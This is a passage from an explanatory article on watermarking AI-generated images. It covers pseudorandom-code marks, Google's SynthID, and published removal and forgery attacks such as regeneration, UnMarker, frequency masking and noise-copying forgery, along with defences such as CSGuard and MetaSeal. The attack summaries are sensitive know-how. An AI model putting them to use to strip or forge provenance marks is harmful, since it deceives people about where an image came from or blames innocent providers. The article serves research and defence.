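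Their own method uses a pseudorandom code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A pseudorandom code also does this, but it produces a new string each time, and its strings look random to anyone without the key.

The key includes a secret list of parity checks and a random mask. Each check picks three of the 16,384 positions, and a string passes if the bits there contain an even number of ones. To mark a picture, the operator draws a random string that passes most of the checks, applies the mask, and uses the result for the signs of the starting noise. The sizes of the numbers remain random. The detector inverts the picture to estimate the starting noise, removes the mask from the recovered signs, and tests whether they pass unusually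 many checks. It gives more weight to numbers farther from zero because inversion is less likely to get their signs wrong.

Suppose the key has 10,000 checks, each using three positions. A random string passes about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. If a watermarked string originally passed every check and inversion gets 20% of the signs wrong, each check still passes with probability (1 + 0.6³)/2, or about 61%. About 6,080 checks then pass, which is more than 20 standard deviations above the average for a random string. Using more positions per check hides the code better but makes it more sensitive to sign errors. With seven positions, only about 5,140 checks would pass, less than 3 standard deviations above that average.

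The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

|Pr[A answers "marked" for the watermarked generator] − Pr[A answers "marked" for the ordinary generator]|

is negligible, even when A can request many pictures and choose each prompt after seeing the earlier results. An undetectable mark can't reduce quality or variety by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently, because that measure would itself give the mark away. But the definition says nothing about how hard the mark is to remove. Post-hoc watermarks can't meet it if somebody has the unmarked original, since any difference between the two files reveals the change.

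Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network to tell 7,500 marked pictures from 7,500 unmarked ones. It soon learned to recognise each of the other watermarks they tried, including Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and Stable Signature, but with the pseudorandom code it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The code left variety practically unchanged, at 0.759. The method also carries 512 bits reliably through many edits, and up to 2,500 in unedited pictures. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method's own detector found every unedited marked picture and 94% of them after compression strong enough to blur them visibly.

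The operator chooses a maximum false-positive rate, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector stays below it for any picture made without knowledge of the key. The proof doesn't depend on what unmarked pictures look like, because the randomness comes from the choice of key. It therefore avoids the problem of biased bits.

The proof of undetectability assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard to solve. The problem is to find the unknown bits in a large set of equations when some of the answers are wrong. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) says that pseudorandom codes still rest on this assumption. Gunn and colleagues also warn that their experimental settings don't meet the conditions of the proof, and they advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis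 of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, later confirmed that practical settings can protect the mark much less than the theory suggests. Their analysis focuses on a version in which anybody may hold the half of the key that adds the mark, which gives an attacker more information than when the operator keeps both halves secret.

*Gaussian Shading++* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses a pseudorandom code to carry only a 32-bit seed, a short number that a program can expand into a longer random-looking sequence. Presumably the detector recovers the seed first and uses it to read the rest of the mark. The pattern could then change with every picture, which would deal with the repeated roses, while the rest of the noise still has room for many copies of the message. The paper also reports tests of third-party verification, whereas the original Gaussian Shading needs the operator's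 cooperation for every check.

### SynthID-Image, a watermark in use

Google chose a post-hoc watermark for SynthID despite the appeal of marks in the noise. Cao and colleagues describe SynthID as in-generation, but according to Google's paper, the image version adds its mark afterwards. By the time the paper appeared, Google had used the system on more than ten billion images and video frames. A post-hoc watermark works with every present and future generator, so one detector can cover them all, while a mark in the noise ties the detector to a particular model. Detecting a mark in the noise also requires inversion, which is slow, and Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders as websites and search engines start checking most of what people upload.

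Because a post-hoc watermark changes the picture, human raters judged whether it was visible. They saw one picture at a time, marked or unmarked, and looked for flaws. Each watermark tested received 10,000 ratings across 1,000 generated images. Automatic quality scores were a poor substitute, since some watermarks that scored well produced flaws that people could easily see. Logos, black-and-white photographs and nearly uniform images are especially difficult to watermark, and the operator can leave some of them unmarked.

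The published tests cover SynthID-O, a version that carries 136 bits and is available to Google's partners. The team applied 30 kinds of ordinary edit to 10,000 photographs and compared SynthID-O with other post-hoc watermarks, including WAM and StegaStamp. The table shows the share of marked images that each detector found when the edits were at their strongest, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

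| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of quality | 99.99% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Spatial changes | 99.97% | 76.0% | about 16% |
| Combinations | 98.1% | 56.0% | about 27% |
| All edits | 99.7% | 83.4% | about 67% |

StegaStamp's watermark survives noise perfectly, but raters found more flaws in its pictures than in any other system's. SynthID-O had the fewest visible flaws and was also the most robust overall. A better-trained system can therefore improve both image quality and robustness, although each system still has a trade-off between them.

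A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean a million false alarms in a billion files, so a service on that scale would need a stricter threshold. The table does not show how many marks SynthID-O would miss at a stricter threshold. Reading the message is also harder than detecting the mark. Under the strongest edits, the decoder read 98.1% of the bits correctly. If errors were spread randomly across all bits, only about 7% of images would return all 136 bits intact. Errors probably cluster in badly damaged images, which would make the real share higher. An operator who needs the exact message would still have to use some of the bits for error correction.

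These tests used ordinary edits, not attacks. Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove the mark, forge it, change its message, or steal the encoder, decoder or secret keys. The danger an attacker poses depends mostly on their access. Google aims to make black-box attacks too expensive to run on a large scale, and does not claim to stop an attacker who has the whole model.

A watermark's security depends partly on who can use the detector and how often. If anyone can submit unlimited images, an attacker can keep changing a picture until the detector's answer changes. The operator can limit the number of queries or admit only certain users. When the paper appeared, only trusted testers had access to Google's verification service. But stricter rules let fewer people check a suspicious picture themselves.

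An attacker with access to the encoder can also subtract a picture from its marked version and study the difference. Google trains the encoder to make each mark depend on the content of its picture, so that a mark taken from one picture is less likely to work on another. The same prompt and random seed should also produce the same marked picture every time, because comparing different versions could reveal the pattern.

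Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't change the marks the encoder put in pictures people have already shared. Later decoders must still detect those marks, including any with a known weakness.

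## Can a watermark be removed?

In Google's tests, SynthID-O's detection rates were high after ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression. An attacker, however, can pick the most damaging edit, combine several, and try again after a failure. Suppose an edit removes the mark from one picture in ten. An ordinary user who applies it once will usually leave the mark in place, but an attacker who can check each result and make 20 independent attempts will remove it about 88% of the time.

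*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) similarly notes that modern post-hoc marks survive recompression, file format conversion and normal editing, but that a determined attacker can weaken them. The best-known method is regeneration, in which the attacker adds noise to the marked picture and has a generative model rebuild it.

### Why noise weakens a mark

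Regeneration with a diffusion model starts with the forward process. In the best case for detecting a post-hoc mark after this step, the detector has both the unmarked picture c and the exact mark m. In this example, m has length 5, measured in standard deviations of the noise e. Such a mark could well be invisible, because if it is spread evenly over the 16,384 numbers of Stable Diffusion's compressed picture, it changes each by only about 0.04.

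After the attacker adds noise, the detector has to choose between two possibilities:

unmarked: √a · c + √(1 − a) · e
marked: √a · (c + m) + √(1 − a) · e

The difference between them has shrunk from 5 to 5√a, and the noise now has a standard deviation of √(1 − a). Measured against that noise, the two are

separation = 5 · √(a / (1 − a))

standard deviations apart. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector has to set its limit 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average. With a = 0.5, the separation is 5, and the detector finds 99.6% of marked pictures. With a = 0.1, the separation is 1.67, and it finds only about a quarter.

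The generative model then rebuilds the picture, but this can't restore the mark because the model receives only the noisy version, without the key. A detector could apply the same rebuilding step to the noisy version, so no test on the rebuilt picture can have a better detection rate than the best test on the noisy one.

A real detector would do worse than this because it usually has no unmarked original. But a mark twice as long would still give a detection rate of about 84% at a = 0.1, so a stronger mark forces the attacker to add more noise. The calculation also assumes that the model gets no other information about the marked picture. An attacker who supplies an outline of the original to keep the result faithful might let part of the mark through.

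The noise damages the picture too. If every value in the compressed picture varied independently with a variance of 1, the best estimate from the noisy version would have a mean squared error of 1 − a, or 0.9 at a = 0.1. But neighbouring values in real pictures are often alike. If 100 of them share the same value, as in a patch of sky, averaging cuts the error to about 0.08. Regeneration can therefore keep the broad shapes while the model generates new fine detail. A rebuilt face may look natural but not quite match the original person.

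Zhao and others have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, as *Authenticated Contradictions* notes. Their proof covers watermarks that change a finished image by a limited amount, according to *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023).

That limit is essential because a mark in the starting noise can change the whole picture. If two pictures are made from unrelated starting noise, and their compressed values again vary independently with a variance of 1, the distance between them is about 181, not 5. Even at a = 0.01, where the picture is almost all noise, they are still 18 standard deviations apart. This doesn't guarantee that a detector can read the mark, since it has to recognise a pattern without the alternative picture for comparison. But to destroy all the evidence, an attacker has to change things that people can see.

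### A patient attacker with a good judge

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as the edits in Google's tests. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks of any kind are impossible, even when the operator keeps the key and the detector secret.

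One assumption is that the attacker can judge quality using a program that scores how well an output answers its prompt. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeated often enough, these changes must also be able to lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker repeatedly makes small changes to the watermarked output, keeping each one only if the result is at least as good as the original. After enough accepted changes, the result hardly depends on the starting point. None of the changes depend on the watermark's key either, so the detector will flag the final output only about as often as it flags unwatermarked content, which is roughly its false-positive rate.

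In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability

(1 − false-positive rate) / 2

or about 49.5% for a false-positive rate of 1%. The factor of one half is there because this version requires the random changes to connect only outputs of at least median quality, so it covers only about half of the starting points. If they connect nearly all good outputs, the success rate approaches 99%. The number of attempts grows with the number of accepted changes needed and shrinks as more changes preserve quality. If the process needs 1,000 accepted changes and one in four is good enough, the attacker has to make about 4,000.

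The theorem doesn't establish how many changes a real picture needs, and the number is still unknown. If it is extremely large, the attack is possible only in theory.

A more serious limitation is that the attack produces a different output of equal quality, which may not show the same thing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cheating student, who can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it doesn't paraphrase the watermarked one. But a forger may need a picture of a particular person in a particular place. The judge would then also have to check for the person and the place, which would leave fewer acceptable pictures for the attack to move between.

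A watermark works by selecting a small, secret subset of the good outputs, so it needs a prompt that allows many of them. Zhang and colleagues use this to answer the objection that some prompts allow too few good outputs for the attack to work. If a prompt has only one correct answer, which an attacker couldn't change without spoiling it, that answer can't be watermarked in the first place.

This answer is less convincing for marks in the starting noise. The operator chooses the noise before the picture exists and can use any picture of a rose that fits the prompt. An attacker who wants to keep a particular picture has much less freedom. The theorem therefore shows that such a mark can't stop an attacker who will accept any good picture of a rose, but it doesn't settle whether the mark can survive when the attacker has to preserve the original.

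Zhang and colleagues experimented mostly on text, but they also attacked two image watermarks, Stable Signature and the default mark of Stable Diffusion. At each step, an older diffusion model repainted a small random square, and a program trained on human preferences decided whether to keep the change. They stopped after 100 accepted changes. If each square covered 2% of the picture and was placed at random, those changes would have repainted about 87% of the picture at least once.

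After the attack, the average p-value (the probability that an unmarked picture would score as high by chance) rose from 0.000006 to 0.059 for Stable Signature and from 0.000018 to 0.206 for the default mark. GPT-4 judged the pictures only slightly worse after the attack. However, 0.059 is only just above the usual limit of 0.05, and the averages don't show how many individual pictures escaped detection.

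Zhang and colleagues call these image results preliminary because the model that repainted the pictures was not much weaker than the models that generated them. Anyone who has a model of that quality without a watermark could often generate a new picture instead of removing a watermark from an existing one. They also did not test watermarks embedded in the starting noise.

### How much of the message survives?

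*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) studies watermarks placed in a generator's random input, such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. It analyzes how much of a message could survive if an attacker passed the output through the same generator again, once or many times.

In their simplest model, each number in the output is a sum:

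output = scene + U + Z

The scene is what the prompt calls for, U is the random input that carries the mark, and Z is fresh noise that nobody controls. All three follow normal distributions. The mark must not change the statistics of the output at all. The attacker must also preserve these statistics, so simply wrecking the file is not allowed.

Each regeneration keeps a proportion β of whatever is not part of the scene and fills in the rest with new randomness. After L rounds, the best possible mark can carry

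½ · log₂ [ v / (v − β^(2L) · u · (1 − 2^(−2k))) ]

bits per number. Here u is the variance of U, v is the variance of U and Z together, and k is the length of the secret key in bits per number. The table uses one of the paper's examples, with u = 4, v = 5 and k = 2. The mildest attack changes the output as little as regeneration can. The medium attack causes a squared change halfway between that and drawing a completely new output for the same scene.

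| Rounds of regeneration | Bits per number, mildest attack | Bits per number, medium attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

If regeneration adds any fresh noise, enough repetitions will leave the watermark's message too short to be useful, but they also change the output. After ten rounds of the mildest attack, the squared change is about two-thirds of what a completely new draw would cause. The scene stays the same, but most of what distinguished the original output is lost.

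Even at 0.06 bits per value, 16,384 independent values could carry almost 1,000 bits in total. A detector that only has to decide whether a mark is present needs far fewer. That total is the upper limit for any watermark, and existing methods may fall well short of it.

Jeon and colleagues prove that, for a single round, one code and one detector can withstand every attack the model allows up to a given amount of change, even if the detector doesn't know the scene. For repeated rounds, they analyse only one natural sequence of attacks, and a better-chosen sequence might remove more of the watermark. Real pictures also don't consist of independent, normally distributed numbers, so the table can't be used to predict how many regenerations a Tree-Ring watermark would survive.

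### What attackers have achieved

Researchers began to compare removal attacks systematically around 2024. *Authenticated Contradictions* reports that the winner of that year's removal challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used regeneration to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. WAVES, a benchmark from the same year, tested watermarks under a standard set of attacks. According to *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (Aistov, Abud and colleagues, 2026), WAVES confirmed that marks like Tree-Ring withstand changes that usually defeat post-hoc marks.

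UnMarker, a tool from the University of Waterloo, works without any knowledge of the watermark or access to the detector. Its designers reason that a watermark must be invisible and survive cropping and resizing, and that only the picture's frequencies, the pattern of coarse and fine variation across it, can hold such a mark. UnMarker looks for unusual frequencies and disturbs them. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the attack worked more than half the time on different systems, including SynthID and Stable Signature. That result is weaker than its claim that the tool can remove any AI image watermark. It is still serious, because the attacker needs to know nothing about the watermark, but someone who needs one particular picture to pass might well fail and, without access to the detector, would have no way of knowing.

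Aistov and colleagues tested UnMarker, two forms of regeneration and their own attack, called latent frequency masking, on the same six watermarks for diffusion models. The table gives averages over the six, using 1,000 prompts from a public collection and a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker wants a low detection rate, a low pixel error and a high structural similarity to the marked picture.

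| Attack | Marked pictures still detected | Typical pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Regeneration | 51% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Repeated regeneration | 42% | 10% | 0.55 |
| UnMarker | 35% | 23% | 0.27 |
| Frequency masking, random values | 36% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Frequency masking, regenerated values | 44% | 4% | 0.90 |

Repeating the regeneration removed more marks and did more damage, as the theory would suggest, though the gain over a single round was modest.

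UnMarker's quality scores are very poor, which is hard to reconcile with the university's description of changes that the naked eye can't detect. This may be partly because these measures compare pictures pixel by pixel, so a slight sideways shift gives a bad score even if the picture looks fine. But a separate score that rates each picture on its own also fell, from 0.87 to 0.70, while it stayed at about 0.85 for both versions of frequency masking. UnMarker therefore seems to have visibly damaged the pictures, at least in this test.

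At the stricter limit that a large service needs, detectors would miss more of the attacked pictures than the table shows.

### Replacing the coarse waves

Frequency masking targets watermarks that sit in a predictable place. The attacker compresses the marked picture with a public diffusion model's encoder and splits the result into waves, from coarse to fine. The attacker then replaces some of the coarsest waves and expands the result back into a picture. The new values are either random, which is very fast, or taken from a regenerated copy, which does less damage because it resembles the original.

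Aistov and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same public model that made the picture and can query the detector, but doesn't have the key, the prompt or an unmarked copy. They tuned the attack separately for each watermark by trying 20 variants on 100 marked pictures. If each result took one query, tuning took 2,000 queries per watermark. The same settings then worked on new pictures. An operator who limits queries or keeps the encoder private would make this tuning harder.

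They also prove a limit on the damage. If x is the marked picture and x′ the attacked one, then

‖x − x′‖ ≤ (error from compressing and expanding x) + L · (change to the replaced waves)

where L is the most by which the model's decoder can magnify a small change. The formula explains why it pays to replace as few waves as possible, with values close to the old ones. L may be large for a real decoder, however, and the limit says nothing about whether the mark will disappear.

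Detection fell close to zero for five of the six marks, including Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, when the attack was strong enough. Tree-Ring is an obvious target because it puts its rings in the coarsest waves of the starting noise. In a separate test of Tree-Ring, replacing those waves with random values left only 0.1% of marks detectable, with a typical pixel error of 11%. Using regenerated values instead cut the error to 4% but left 38.5% of marks detectable. Compressing and expanding the pictures removed no marks.

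The MaXsive watermark survived the version of the attack that used regenerated values, although random values could remove it. Aistov and colleagues think this is because MaXsive withstands regeneration, so the regenerated copy still contained the mark and the attack put it back.

Gaussian Shading resisted almost every attack. It spreads copies of each bit throughout the compressed image, so replacing one part leaves many copies intact. If an attack randomised half of the recovered signs, half of those would still be right by chance. Only a quarter of all signs would then be wrong, and the majority vote could still correct nearly all the errors.

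Only UnMarker and rotation got past Gaussian Shading, and both scored badly for picture quality. Rotation's score may be misleading, because turning a picture moves nearly every pixel but leaves it just as usable. Gaussian Shading's original tests did not include rotation. A detector could check several angles, but it would then need a higher threshold to keep false alarms down.

An ordinary edit can thus defeat a watermark that withstands sophisticated attacks. Even if a watermark survives many kinds of changes, an attacker may still find one that it doesn't survive.

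### Losing the mark by accident

Many people now edit their pictures with diffusion models, and they may remove a watermark without meaning to. *WaTeRFlow* (Jeong, In and colleagues, 2025) measured how well watermarks survive when a marked picture is turned into a short video. For VINE, a 100-bit mark designed to survive editing with diffusion models, the detector read 99.99% of the bits correctly in the original picture but only 73.92% on average in the video's frames. An older mark dropped to 63.4%.

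If the bits were independent, an average VINE frame, with 74 matches, would be nearly 5 standard deviations above chance, so a detector could probably still find the mark. Reading the message would be much harder with a quarter of its bits wrong. The older mark would be less than 3 standard deviations above chance and would barely pass a detection threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate.

Jeong and colleagues then trained a new mark on simulated video generation. It reached 84.96% on average and 96.93% in the first frame, which stays closest to the original picture. Designers can evidently recover some of the loss when they know which change to prepare for.

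*Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) and *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argue that ordinary diffusion editing is a general threat to post-hoc marks. An editing program also adds noise and rebuilds the picture, and the model tends to treat a faint mark as more noise to remove. The reasoning is sound, but both papers describe the figures in their tables as hypothetical, so those figures are not evidence of how often this happens.

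Gu and colleagues may also overstate the loss, because they compare the mark's power with the noise in each value of the compressed picture. In the worked example with a = 0.5, that ratio is only about 0.0015, but the ideal detector still finds 99.6% of the marks because it adds up weak evidence from all 16,384 values.

### SynthID under public testing

Far more people can now test SynthID than when Google described it in 2025. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that people had used the verification feature in its Gemini app 50 million times. Google was also extending detection to its search engine and browser. Wider access makes the watermark more useful, but it also gives attackers more chances to check whether they have removed it.

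In April 2026, Google denied a public claim that SynthID had been reverse-engineered. Reverse-engineering could mean learning roughly where the mark sits, which may be enough to weaken it in some pictures. It could also mean recovering the encoder, which would also make it possible to put the mark on genuine photographs. A picture that no longer triggers the detector is evidence that someone has learned roughly where the mark sits, but not that they have recovered the encoder.

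To find out how often removal works, a tester would have to attack many newly marked pictures, submit them to Google's own detector, and report both the share that escaped detection and the damage to the pictures. Press tests with a handful of examples can show only that removal is possible. Some failures are likely even without a deliberate attack, since SynthID-O missed about 2% of marked images after the strongest combinations of ordinary edits.

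### Traces of the removal

An attacker who removes a watermark may still be caught. Regeneration replaces a picture's fine detail with detail generated by a model, and a detector trained on such pictures might recognise them. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) treats removing the watermark and leaving no forensic traces as separate goals for an attacker, and covers five publicly available attacks.

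A detector trained to find traces of watermark removal may miss attacks it wasn't trained on. It also lacks the main advantage of a keyed watermark, which lets the operator calculate or control the rate of false alarms. Innocent editing with a diffusion model could leave much the same traces as deliberate removal, so the traces might show that a model had rebuilt the picture but not why.

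## Can a watermark be forged, and what do signed records add?

A forger adds a company's watermark to a picture the company never marked, whereas removing a watermark hides the fact that a model made the picture. A forged mark on a genuine photograph of a crime lets the culprit dismiss the photograph as generated. If the picture is an offensive fake from elsewhere, the mark shifts the blame to the company or one of its customers.

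*Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) distinguishes removal from forgery by the errors they cause. Removal makes a detector miss marked pictures, while forgery makes it accept pictures the model never produced. People already have reason to doubt a negative result, since many generators add no mark, but they may treat a positive one as close to proof. A low published false-positive rate, such as one in a million, does not protect against forgery, because it applies only to unmarked pictures that nobody has tampered with.

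Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaSeal* that forgery does more harm than removal when a watermark's purpose is to name a source. Removal only leaves the source unknown, while forgery gets an innocent company or artist blamed. A bank trying to catch generated identity photographs would probably worry more about removal, since a missing mark lets those fakes through. Resisting removal also conflicts with resisting forgery, because the more changes a mark survives, the more altered pictures the detector accepts as the owner's.

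### Averaging many marked pictures

Some watermarks add nearly the same pattern to every picture. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, estimate such a pattern by subtraction:

estimated pattern = average of marked pictures − average of unmarked pictures

Suppose the mark changes a pixel by 1% of the brightness range, while the pictures vary by 25% at that pixel. The mark is invisible in a single picture. In an average of 5,000 pictures, the variation shrinks to 25%/√5,000, or about 0.35%. The difference between such an average of marked pictures and one of unmarked pictures varies by about 0.5%, so the mark begins to stand out, and the attacker can combine evidence from thousands of pixels. The unmarked pictures can be any large collection from the internet, not only the originals.

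Tree-Ring watermarks can be forged, even though the method puts its rings in the starting noise rather than the finished picture. Yang and colleagues found that the rings leave a faint ripple that looks much the same in every generated picture. When they added this ripple to unmarked pictures, the detector accepted the forgeries.

Averaging fails if the mark changes from picture to picture. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports that averaging works well on CIN and MBRS, two post-hoc watermarks that hardly depend on the picture, but not on Video Seal, whose mark depends heavily on it. The paper's own method, which extracts the mark from a single picture, did much better than averaging on Video Seal, so adapting the mark to each picture prevents forgery by averaging but not necessarily by other methods.

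An operator can also use several keys, so that the attacker's average mixes different patterns. Yang and colleagues tested this defense against removal but not forgery. After the attack, Tree-Ring's detector ranked a marked picture above an unmarked one more than 70% of the time with three keys, compared with less than 20% with one.

### Copying the starting noise

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes another kind of attack, which needs only one marked picture. It uses inversion, the same operation that the detector relies on. The attacker inverts somebody else's marked picture with a different, freely available diffusion model to estimate the picture's starting noise. The estimate contains the watermark, so the attacker can copy it without knowing the key or how the watermark works.

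The attacker can then use the noise to generate a new picture with any prompt, or alter an existing picture, such as a real photograph, until its own inverted noise resembles the copied noise. Müller and colleagues tried both methods on four target models, always using the same older version of Stable Diffusion for the attack. The table gives the share of forgeries that the real detector accepted, at a false-positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

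| Target model | Altered picture, Gaussian Shading | Altered picture, Tree-Ring | New picture, Gaussian Shading | New picture, Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime version of the attacker's model | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 89.6% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% | 65.6% | 12.8% |

An attacker who made several new pictures and kept the best did better still, reaching 88% for Gaussian Shading and 35% for Tree-Ring on FLUX.1. Averaging 5,000 marked pictures forged Tree-Ring 90% to 100% of the time on all four models but never forged Gaussian Shading, which used a fresh key for every picture.

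When the detector accepted a Gaussian Shading forgery, it also identified which of 100,000 customers had made the original marked picture.

Müller and colleagues found that the attack worked best when the two models compressed pictures in similar ways, even if their developers had trained them separately on different data. This may explain the lower success rates on FLUX.1, which has a very different design. After the longest runs, the altered photographs differed from the originals by a typical pixel error of about 10% of the brightness range, though Müller and colleagues attribute much of this to slightly shifted edges. They could protect faces and writing from these changes.

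A match requirement strict enough to exclude the forgeries would also reject many real marks. Genuine marked pictures match less well after compression or added noise, so their scores overlap with those of the forgeries.

Tamim and colleagues, students in Bangladesh, repeated the attack on Tree-Ring using free cloud computing. The detector accepted five of their six forgeries, all six genuine marked pictures and none of six unmarked ones. Each forgery took about five and a half minutes. Six trials with a single key are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack needs little equipment.

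Forging a watermark may be easier than removing one. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025) reports this for its own attack, particularly on Gaussian Shading and other marks that can take many different values. Tree-Ring was harder to forge because its simpler pattern occupies only part of the noise. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that works on both Gaussian Shading and Tree-Ring without a slow search for the right alteration.

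Müller and colleagues also ran their method in reverse to remove watermarks. Gaussian Shading, which resists most removal attacks, became undetectable on all four models, but the altered images had a typical pixel error of about 7% to 9%.

### Can a provider recognise a copy?

A forger who uses the wrong model gets a slightly wrong estimate of the noise. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, derive a lower limit for this error, assuming the noise follows a normal distribution:

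error ≥ D + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I))

Here R is the amount of information the attacker can carry over from the marked picture, I is a penalty for using a different model, and σ² is the variance of the noise. D measures the mismatch between the two models. As R grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but D remains, so extra computing power can't make the copy perfect.

An imperfect forgery can still pass, because Gaussian Shading stores many copies of each bit, which compensate for the forger's errors as well as damage from editing. Lee and colleagues propose examining the recovered noise before checking the watermark. They found that a forgery shifts the noise in a systematic direction and distorts its local structure, whereas random errors would do neither. They report that this test separates forgeries from genuine watermarked pictures in many settings and still works after common edits.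 In theory, it would not detect a forger who used the same model as the provider, because there would be no mismatch between the models.

*CSGuard* tries to prevent the copying itself. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, give the provider a secret matrix A and make generation depend on it. At one step, the sampler takes its current estimate z of the clean data and records y = Az. In later steps, it adjusts each new estimate to agree with that record:

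z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which makes this the smallest change for which Az′ = y. For example, if z = (3, 1), A adds the two numbers, and y = 6, the sum has to rise from 4 to 6, so the formula adds 1 to each number and gives (4, 2). The detector applies a similar constraint when it inverts the picture. A forger without A can't apply it, so the detector should recover the noise less accurately from a forgery.

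In the main test, the attacker used a different model from the provider. Forgeries of six existing noise-based watermarks succeeded 90.63% to 100% of the time, compared with 28.12% for CSGuard. CSGuard's detector still identified every unedited genuine picture, and the method added less than 1% to the computation time. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 32 pictures. If that was the sample size, 28.12% means nine successful forgeries, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 45%.

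The low rate also depends on a very strict threshold, set for a false-positive rate of one in ten billion. The forgeries matched 70.26% of the bits on average. If the mark has 256 bits, as in Gaussian Shading, the threshold at this false-positive rate is about 70%. At the more usual rate of one in a million, it would be about 65%, and many more forgeries would pass. The strict threshold also makes genuine pictures harder to detect, and the detector found only about 80% of them after editing.

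CSGuard offers little protection if the attacker has a model from the same family. Forgery then succeeded 87.5% of the time against one version of Stable Diffusion and 93.75% against another, even though the attacker lacked the secret matrix. An additional check on the recovered noise distinguished genuine pictures from these forgeries with 79.68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is serious for any provider that builds on a public model because an attacker can download the same one.

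The six marks in the main test included the pseudorandom code of Gunn and colleagues, and every forgery of it succeeded. The proof that limits the code's false positives doesn't cover these forgeries, because noise copied from a marked picture carries information about the key. *Reject and Report* (2026) proposes a mark that is meant to be undetectable and to make forgeries evident.

### Signing a description of the picture

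MetaSeal uses a digital signature. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to create signatures. An image-to-text model writes a short description of the picture. The owner signs the description, encodes the description and signature in a QR code, and hides the code in the picture with a neural network. When someone checks a picture, the network extracts the code and a program tests the signature.

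The QR code adds error correction, which can repair moderate damage. Without it, a signature fails if even one bit is wrong. If an edit had a 1% chance of damaging each of the 512 bits, the whole signature would survive only about 0.6% of the time.

MetaSeal's signatures always passed verification on unedited pictures. They passed about 97% of the time after 5% of the picture was cropped away, and about 83% of the time after a quarter was. They survived only mild JPEG compression (quality above 84 out of 100), so an ordinary website could destroy a signature by re-saving the picture.

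Regeneration also defeated the watermark. In the example that Zhou and colleagues publish, the code could no longer be read from the rebuilt picture. Measured against the unmarked original, the rebuilt picture had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.23 decibels, compared with 35.58 for the marked picture, so the typical pixel error rose from about 1.7% to 6.9% of the brightness range. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss of quality makes the stolen picture less valuable. But structural similarity fell only from 0.965 to 0.909, and somebody who wants to spread the picture on social media may not mind.

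Copying a whole code threatens MetaSeal's purpose more directly, because the description and signature inside it still match. Zhou and colleagues tried to move codes to other pictures by blending them in and by training a substitute network, and the codes in the examples they show were unreadable. Both attacks assumed that the forger didn't have the original network. That network is reversible, so anyone who can run it to extract codes could also use it to hide them. Letting everyone check pictures on their own computers would therefore give forgers the original network. A checker would then have to compare the signed description with the picture, and a description such as "a man speaking at a podium" would fit pictures of many different men.

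### Proving authorship without a hidden mark

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, add nothing to the picture. They tie the random seed that determines the starting noise to the author's name:

seed = f(author's identifier; settings, prompt, random bits)

The function f is a cryptographic hash, so nobody can make it produce a chosen number. Changing the random bits gives a new seed, so an author can still try many versions of a picture.

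The author has to register a unique identifier, use a public model that accepts a chosen seed, and keep the prompt, settings and random bits for every picture worth defending. None of this has to be secret. But the method doesn't work for pictures already made with ordinary seeds, or on a service that sets the seed for its customers.

If there is a dispute, an adjudicator generates the picture again from the author's records. The adjudicator compresses the disputed picture with the model's encoder and compares the two:

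similarity = (1/d) · (sum of X_i · Y_i)

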